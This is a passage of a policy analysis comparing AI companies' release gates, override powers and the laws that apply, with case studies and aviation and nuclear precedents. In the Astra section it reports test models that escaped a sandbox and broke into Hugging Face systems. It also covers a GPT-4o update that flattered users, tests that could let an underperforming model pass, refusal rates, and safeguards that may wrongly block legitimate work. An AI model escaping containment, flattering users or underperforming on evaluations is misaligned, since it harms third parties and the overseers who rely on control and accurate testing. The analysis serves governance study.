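The chief executive or the designated person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The same person can also decide without hearing from the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore can't block a release by never finishing its review, but a release can also go ahead without its recommendation. If the group does reach a negative verdict, the engineers who built the model must follow it, but the chief executive doesn't have to.

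OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major releases, the company also publishes its reasons for going ahead. But the framework does not specifically require it to tell the public when the chief executive overrules the group, so an outsider could read the published reasons without learning of the disagreement.

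Only the board can overrule the chief executive in this process, but the framework does not require the company to wait for the board before a release. Reversing the decision would do little once anyone had downloaded the weights.

### OpenAI's rule for halting development

The framework's rule for Critical models is stricter, and is the closest thing to a hard block in either company's rules. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

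Read literally, though, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what the safeguards should be. A separate passage still requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive judge whether they do. It is also unclear whether "further development" means work on that model or every model of similar ability.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got this far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed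 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors work inside the company for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

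The rule applies to training and testing that give the more capable models access to tools. It is easier to apply than a similar rule for releases would be, because staff can restart a paused training run the same day, and they are investigating one event instead of estimating everything a model might do after release. But it shows that a company can require evidence for continuing instead of evidence for stopping. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers asked Thiokol's engineers for evidence against launching.

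### The document OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its levels for loss of control, as exploratory.

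Under the release rule in this document, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk enough. No one can waive this rule, but the chief executive decides which remaining risks to accept under the Preparedness Framework, which the document cites for how decisions work. The rule therefore blocks a release only when the chief executive considers the model too dangerous.

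Two of OpenAI's practices under this framework would be useful in any exception process. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it writes down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred, much as the outpatient researchers checked whether doctors had ordered the tests they promised. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. Anthropic did the same with its biological threshold in 2025.

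### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy used to contain an ordinary gate. Version 2.2, from May 2025, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It mostly requires the company to assess its risks and explain its decisions.

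The main document under the new policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers public models and some that only staff can use, and must explain whether their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis for a new release only if it considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans to develop or deploy models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The policy sets out no procedure for either body to reverse the decision, although a board has general powers over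 a chief executive.

The officer may have a veto, since the policy names two people and the officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. But the policy does not state what happens if the two disagree. It also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, and a veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the person who uses it. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and so both interprets the rule and helps decide whether a model satisfies it.

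Anthropic has a rule for departures from its own safeguards. It promises either to keep its practices consistent with its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy differences, generally in the next report. If it weakened a safeguard the day after a report came out, the public might not hear about it for six months. Anthropic also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this promise does not cover temporary changes. A temporary change during a launch could matter a great deal, and the rule does not specify who must approve it or when it must end.

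Other parts of the policy make it harder to hide a bad decision. At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. With so many people reading the report, senior staff are less likely to miss a serious risk the way NASA's senior staff missed the O-ring waivers.

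When Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, the policy also requires it to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company reviews models before its staff use them.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The promise covers only what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or are part of a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

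If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor can lift the block by catching up, even if the model is no safer.

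In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

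Anthropic does not promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. Its promises to delay also do not cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not replace the research staff. For that danger, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as its current ones. It aims to meet, but does not commit to, the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry.

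Anthropic can always be more cautious than its policy requires. In April 2026, it added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. But outsiders can't count on a pause that the company isn't required to make.

### Using other companies' models as a reason to go ahead

Both companies have a marginal-risk clause. OpenAI's applies if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then change the level of safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets three conditions:

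- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The last condition sets a floor that can be very low. Suppose that attackers get past OpenAI's safeguards in 1 per cent of attempts and past a rival's in 20 per cent. OpenAI could let its own rate rise to 19 per cent and still be the more protective company. If an attacker tries each model once and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting past at least one would rise from about 21 to 35 per cent. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but whether it does depends almost entirely on how the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive estimate that risk.

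Other companies' models can also affect a decision when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' systems, among other factors. It could therefore find OpenAI's safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are worse. The framework requires OpenAI to publicly acknowledge a formal adjustment to its required safeguards, but does not clearly require this when the group uses the same reasoning in an ordinary judgement.

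Anthropic's clause changes who must approve the decision when a comparison with other developers plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's systems high and relies even partly on such a comparison, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, how this affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that risk is a small share of the industry's total.

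Anthropic's clause comes closer to a proper exception process than anything else in the two companies' rules, because a weaker argument for release needs approval from people outside management. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide whether the comparison plays a major or minor role, and the policy does not specify who. The chief executive and the officer, who approve the report, would avoid the need for outside approval by calling the role minor. The clause also sets no minimum standard like OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the other developer.

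### The company rules side by side

| | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A report is due every three to six months, or a release is significantly more capable | A new or changed deployment might reach a threshold | Deployment of a model that the EU code or California law covers |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Same as the Preparedness Framework |
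| Who else must approve | Board and trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can reverse the decision | No procedure stated | Board | Same as the Preparedness Framework |
| What the company records | Public Risk Report, with noteworthy deviations in the next one | Internal record of the group's reasoning, and public reasons for major releases | Written justification and the conditions that would undermine it |
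| Who approves amendments | Board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or a designated person, after advice from the group | Legal staff run the process, and boards oversee major changes |
| When the company publishes amendments | By the day they take effect | No deadline stated | Within 30 days, with reasons |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the person who can release a model can also change the framework. Anthropic separates the two powers by requiring its board to approve any amendment that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose. This puts some check on the executives, although a board that meets them every month may still be sympathetic to them.

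None of the three documents requires a delay before an amendment takes effect, and none exempts a model already awaiting release from the amended rules. Anthropic could publish a looser rule and use it the same day, provided its board had agreed. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public explanation could come a month after the change.

A company can also change a test without amending its policy. Anthropic's first policy specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped this approach, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a good reason, but it leaves the people who run the process in control of the measurement, which can decide a case by itself.

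The rules may soon change again. OpenAI plans to extend its framework to cover training as well as release, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a separate policy on the speed of development.

### How outsiders rate the rules

In their 2025 comparisons of company policies, METR found halting conditions in most of the policies and SaferAI gave them all low grades. Both findings can be right, because a company can name a condition for halting and still let its own executives decide whether it has been met.

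OpenAI's halting rule partly meets SaferAI's call for a firm commitment to pause, but only for Critical models. Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to that commitment than its current one does, so any 2025 grade of its policy applies to a stricter rule than the company has now.

### What the law adds

According to Williams and Freund, laws in California, New York and the European Union build on company policies. The laws therefore share some of the policies' limits. They mostly require a developer to have a process and describe it, and leave the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough.

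The European Union comes closest to a legal release gate. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Act, the law behind the code, is binding. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Developers don't need permission before a release, so this power is more like a product recall than a gate.

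California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or require anyone to approve a release. If the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, a chief executive who accepts a large risk has probably complied with it. A firm promise to halt would be easier to break and therefore more likely to lead to a fine, which gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

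It therefore matters which document counts as the framework under the law. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, but the instruction to halt development of Critical models is in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic treats its policy as voluntary and meets California's requirements through a separate document. So both companies make their strictest promises outside the documents that are most clearly enforceable by law. A regulator might still object if a company misled the public about those promises, but that would be a harder case to make than a breach of the framework.

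Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 2 March, and publish its reasons on 31 March. Having to give reasons may discourage a change that the developer would be embarrassed to explain, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to object before the release.

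New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes duties to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking compliance by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its own process, but possibly only months after the model went on sale.

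An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The government's power to stop the models came from export control law, which was written for other purposes, rather than from the order's testing arrangement.

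| | Main duty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess systemic risks and, for signatories, go ahead only if they are acceptable | The company decides beforehand, and the Commission can seek withdrawal afterwards |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, and justify changes | No, but it can fine a company that breaks its own rules |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a framework and report incidents | No approval required |
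| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Undergo independent annual audits | No approval required |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | No, although export controls can |

### Evaluators who cannot say no

Governments and companies are both giving outside evaluators a larger role. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes that even a mandatory evaluation does little to constrain a developer if the evaluator cannot block the release and the developer may proceed after a deadline. The 30-day period in the executive order has this weakness, since a developer could take part, receive a worrying result on the last day, and release the model anyway.

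Anthropic's policy similarly does not make a release wait for comments from external reviewers. A review is required only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, by which time the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

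A deadline stops an evaluator who lacks staff or opposes the release from holding up a model indefinitely by never reporting, which is the same problem that OpenAI's filibuster rule addresses. But if the release goes ahead by default when time runs out, the developer gains from a slow or confused evaluation, and if it stays blocked, the evaluator has little reason to hurry. A law could reduce both problems by letting the evaluator extend the deadline once, provided the evaluator gives written reasons and the extension can be appealed to someone else.

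In November 2026, Amodei proposed US legislation that would go beyond disclosure. His outline includes testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Unlike reviewers who receive a finished report, they could notice a problem while the company still had time to fix it. But the chief executive could still go ahead with a release unless the law also let the evaluators block it or take the matter to someone who could.

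## What happened when release gates were put under pressure

Because company rules leave most release decisions to executives, the wording of a gate can matter less than what people do when it delays a launch. Seven cases from 2022 to 2026 have enough public information to compare. The public record doesn't show a named person deciding to release a model that had failed a gate in any of them. In six cases, people skipped a step, trusted good test results over a warning, rewrote the rule or delayed the work. In the seventh, the US government intervened.

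### Skipped steps and an unheeded warning

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major new models before release. While preparing an AI version of its Bing search engine, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India without the board's approval. The public learned of this only in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had given its approval afterwards. There is no public record of who decided to go ahead, or why.

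Anthropic's lapses, which it disclosed in October 2024, were smaller. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, it had also left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. This was potentially more serious than the delay, because a model that underperforms on a test for dangerous capabilities can pass when it should fail. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

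In April 2025 OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It relied on the test and trial results over the testers' concerns and released the update on 25 April. The new version praised bad ideas, fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

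Within a week, OpenAI published an account of the GPT-4o mistake and called the release the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. The release was a false pass rather than an override, because no formal test had failed and the testers could not stop it. Under OpenAI's promise, someone still has to decide how much doubt among testers is enough to stop a launch.

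### Rules that changed before a launch

In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 in force.

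The change was in the published policy, but Anthropic did little to draw attention to it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for quietly weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it. There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Anthropic describes the ASL-3 rules on misuse as mainly a defence against people with fairly modest resources, and a determined insider is much harder to defend against. People also tend to notice problems with a rule when they first have to apply it.

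Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard. If it would have, the amendment could have waited until after the launch. If not, the amendment had the same effect as an override, except that nobody had to record that the model's security fell short.

Anthropic made a much bigger amendment in February 2026, when it removed its pause commitment, but this was not tied to a particular launch. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where the old rule might have forced a long halt. It cited ambiguous tests, safeguards it could not build alone, and the political climate. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It replaced some of the old commitments with a list of safety goals that it described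 as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to grade its own progress.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi collects earlier statements by the company's staff. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a sceptic that the conditions under which it would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The old escape clause applied only when a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, but thezvi reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to pass it first.

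Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for amendments. Hubinger says he meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026 and is looking for more effective commitments.

Hubinger's defence fits the wording of the policy, but it does not address the concerns of people who relied on what employees told them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that Anthropic made the promise and benefited from it. thezvi gives the company credit for announcing the change openly instead of making it quietly just before a release, but thinks it should still lose trust.

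thezvi also made a prediction that later events can test. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself, the blogger promised to admit in public to having been wrong. The training delay of at least six weeks that Amodei revealed in November may qualify, although people could disagree about whether six weeks is an extended period.

### Why OpenAI slowed work on Astra

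The most detailed case is Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level. The case began in July 2026, when other models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off its usual product safeguards for the test. It also wasn't monitoring the models, because it had underestimated what they could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

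OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training.

Soon afterwards, new tests of Astra raised a separate concern. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability in Astra, and it announced that conclusion the next day.

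OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned training run. The company was moving safety research to the new systems first.

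OpenAI said the security work had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

OpenAI paused while both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Four days before OpenAI gave details of its pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The delay therefore put OpenAI at risk of falling behind its closest rival.

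OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of those 27 days was a delay.

### Did OpenAI keep its own rule?

There are two plausible readings of whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

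On the favourable reading, the rule applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, which it announced on 1 September. By then it had written stricter requirements, which is all the rule literally requires, and moved much of its work to systems that met them. In August, before it was sure that the model was Critical, OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new requirements, which on this reading was more than it had to do.

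Under a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out Critical ability. The framework calls for "extreme caution" even with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level. Some training and testing continued while the company worked out its new requirements. The framework also leaves the Critical standard undefined, and the planned update was still unfinished on 18 August, when Astra may already have been over the threshold.

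The favourable reading fits the rule's wording better, but the rule's apparent purpose was to have the safeguards settled before work on such a dangerous model continued, which supports the strict reading. OpenAI had less than four weeks to write the standard and judge whether it had met it, while a valuable model was on hold. It may have worked out what safety required and then built it, or settled for what it could build in time. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared what the company did with that standard.

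OpenAI deserves credit for how it interpreted the capability threshold. The definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the evidence that OpenAI described centred on a browser, an operating system and the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A company trying to avoid the Critical classification could have argued that these were too few. But by 1 September OpenAI's safeguards were nearly ready, so declaring the model Critical was much less disruptive than it would have been in early August.

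### Releasing a Critical model

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about the safeguards to make its recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. The card does not indicate that the leaders overruled the group. Because Astra was the first model to reach this level, the case for release depended on new safeguards with little track record.

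As one safeguard, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cybersecurity requests in a set designed to defeat earlier OpenAI models, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the results were independent, someone who tried ten such requests would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore added other layers, including software that checks for and blocks dangerous answers. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

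OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting route into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, tried that route in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This information would have been more useful to outsiders before the launch.

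The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also did not have time to finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Monitoring is one of the safeguards the release depends on, and OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The company at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, the standard version succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time and the Daybreak version 92 per cent.

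Restricting some of a model's functions is less disruptive than holding back the whole model, but it can still block legitimate use. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will get in the way of some legitimate security work and warns that its safeguards might wrongly interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

Shortly before the release, OpenAI retired two of its biological weapons tests and added three. It judged Astra to be below Critical in this area, and Astra scored below the warning level on the new tests. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the retired tests, which were 0 per cent against a warning level of 30 and about 11 per cent against a warning level of 90. Outsiders could therefore see that changing the tests had not changed the verdict, whereas they could not make a similar check when Anthropic narrowed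 its security standard.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, at the end of July, just before the Astra decision. The newspaper said OpenAI divided the team's work among other teams as part of streamlining before the share sale. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

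Both sides agree that separate senior researchers now lead the work on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, so the dispute is partly about whether this still counts as one team. The arrangement could bring in more expertise but also make it harder to challenge a launch over several moderate risks combined. There is no public evidence that it affected the Astra decision.

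### A block from outside the company

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare describes the resulting system as de facto licensing.

When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, this was a hard block, since only the government could lift it. But it was barely a release gate in the usual sense, because there was no published condition for the models to meet. A company that doesn't know what test it has to pass must negotiate instead of fixing the problem. The limits on GPT-5.6 were formally voluntary, but a government request carries more weight when a rival has just been forced to withdraw its models.

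Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that government officials had briefed some companies on a framework for reviewing models before release, but in August companies still did not know how long a review would take or what it was meant to find. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra.

The Commerce Department's action shows that a government can stop a leading company within days, whatever its competitors are doing. But without a public account of the danger and of what changed by 1 July, outsiders can't judge whether the government prevented harm, corrected its own mistake, or gave in to pressure to restore the models.

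### How much competition mattered

Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment, but its role in the other cases is less certain. OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users mainly because the test results were good, and there is no sign that a rival's launch forced it to.

The known delays at both companies lasted only weeks, so they don't show whether a leading company could withstand the much longer halt that Anthropic's old promise might have required.

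Astra is also a poor test of whether a company will stop under competitive pressure alone, because the Hugging Face break-in had made it risky to carry on as before. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. He expects the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are safe.

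Some critics expected Anthropic's retreat in February to make other companies less willing to accept delays. OpenAI paused six months later, which is evidence against the strongest version of that prediction. Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI's example, and in August it was still defending its decision not to pause. It announced its own delay in November, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's pause influenced that decision.

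A better test would be a case where a gate stopped a finished model when there had been no recent incident and a rival was about to launch. None of the seven cases clearly fits. Companies could help by giving an auditor their planned launch dates before testing begins. The auditor could later measure how long failing a gate delayed each release, and whether delays were shorter when a competitor was about to launch.

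### The cases nobody hears about

All of these cases became public somehow, and that affects what they can show. The table covers the six that began inside a company.

| Case | How the public found out | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | A former OpenAI researcher | More than a year later |
| Anthropic's missed policy steps | Anthropic's disclosure | With its next major policy update |
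| GPT-4o update | Users noticed the behaviour | Within days |
| Narrower ASL-3 security standard | Outside readers noticed the new wording | Around the time of the launch |
| Removal of the pause commitment | Anthropic's announcement | When the new policy came out |
| Astra | OpenAI's announcement | The day after it reached its conclusion |

In five of the six cases, the company disclosed the facts or the change was publicly visible. The test in India became known only because an insider spoke out. A table like this would probably miss secret overrides that caused no visible harm, as well as ordinary successes in which a model failed a test and the team fixed it within days.

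The bias could make overrides look more or less common than they are. Suppose that gates stopped 100 releases, and that companies upheld 80 of the blocks and overrode 20, a true override rate of 20 per cent. If the public heard about 5 per cent of the upheld blocks and 40 per cent of the overrides, it would know of four upheld blocks and eight overrides, and the override rate would look like 67 per cent. If companies instead publicised half of the upheld blocks and concealed nine in ten overrides, the public would know of 40 upheld blocks and two overrides, and the rate would look like 5 per cent.

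Most of what outsiders know about Astra comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present its pause as careful and sufficient. Gates on internal use are even harder to study, because no customer sees the model. OpenAI would have struggled to keep the July break-in secret because the victim was outside the company, but a test that went wrong entirely within its own systems might have left no public trace.

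## How to build the gate and the exception process

None of the seven AI cases left a public record of who accepted a failed check, why, and for how long. Published rules require US airlines and nuclear plants to keep such records, and AI companies could copy much of those rules.

### Flying with a broken part

An airliner may take off with broken equipment only if the airline's minimum equipment list allows it. The list specifies which items may be out of order, under what conditions and for how long. According to the FAA, airlines began using such lists in 1953, after regulators decided that an aircraft could meet the level of safety its certificate required with some equipment not working.

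For example, an aircraft that will not fly at night may not need a working landing light. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes the process:

1. A board of FAA and engineering specialists develops a master list for each type of aircraft.
2. The airline writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never looser. The FAA has to approve it, and any later change, before it takes effect.
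3. When a listed item breaks, staff record the fault and meet the conditions on the list, such as switching off a related system or flying lower.
4. The airline repairs the item by a deadline. Depending on its category, this is usually three, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day staff found the fault.
5. The airline may extend a three-day or 10-day deadline once, by no more than the original period, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Further extensions need the FAA's approval. The FAA can take this power away from an airline that abuses it.

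The conditions have to be specific. If an airline allows a navigation device to be broken, it has to state the actual limit, such as staying below 24,000 feet. It cannot write that the device may be broken except "as required by" the regulations.

Two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so supervisors also review how many open faults each aircraft has. Anyone proposing to add an item to the master list must tell the FAA what the next most critical failure would be and how much extra work the fault would give the crew.

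*Inoperative instruments and equipment*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, does not allow a list to include equipment that certification rules require and that is essential for safe flight in all conditions. If such an item breaks, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the FAA issues a special flight permit, so the regulator can override the block but the airline cannot.

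### Breaking a rule in an emergency

The minimum equipment list applies only until take-off. After that, pilots have a broader power under 14 CFR 91.3. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break any general flight rule, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency", according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The pilot must send a written report if the FAA asks for one. Airline staff who use emergency powers must report within 10 days even if the FAA doesn't ask, as it reminded them after Hurricane Katrina.

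Nuclear plants have had a similar power since 1983. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016), at 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary to protect the public and staff see no obvious way to give adequate protection within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first.

The plant then has an hour to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. While the event continues, it must also report how well its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour that staff do not understand. A newer set of reactor rules, including eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, keeps both the power and the prior approval.

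The senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that more senior managers make the decision if they are available. These managers need neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement. An AI company should not copy this part, because a senior executive may know less about the failure and have more to gain from carrying on.

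### Exceptions that are not emergencies

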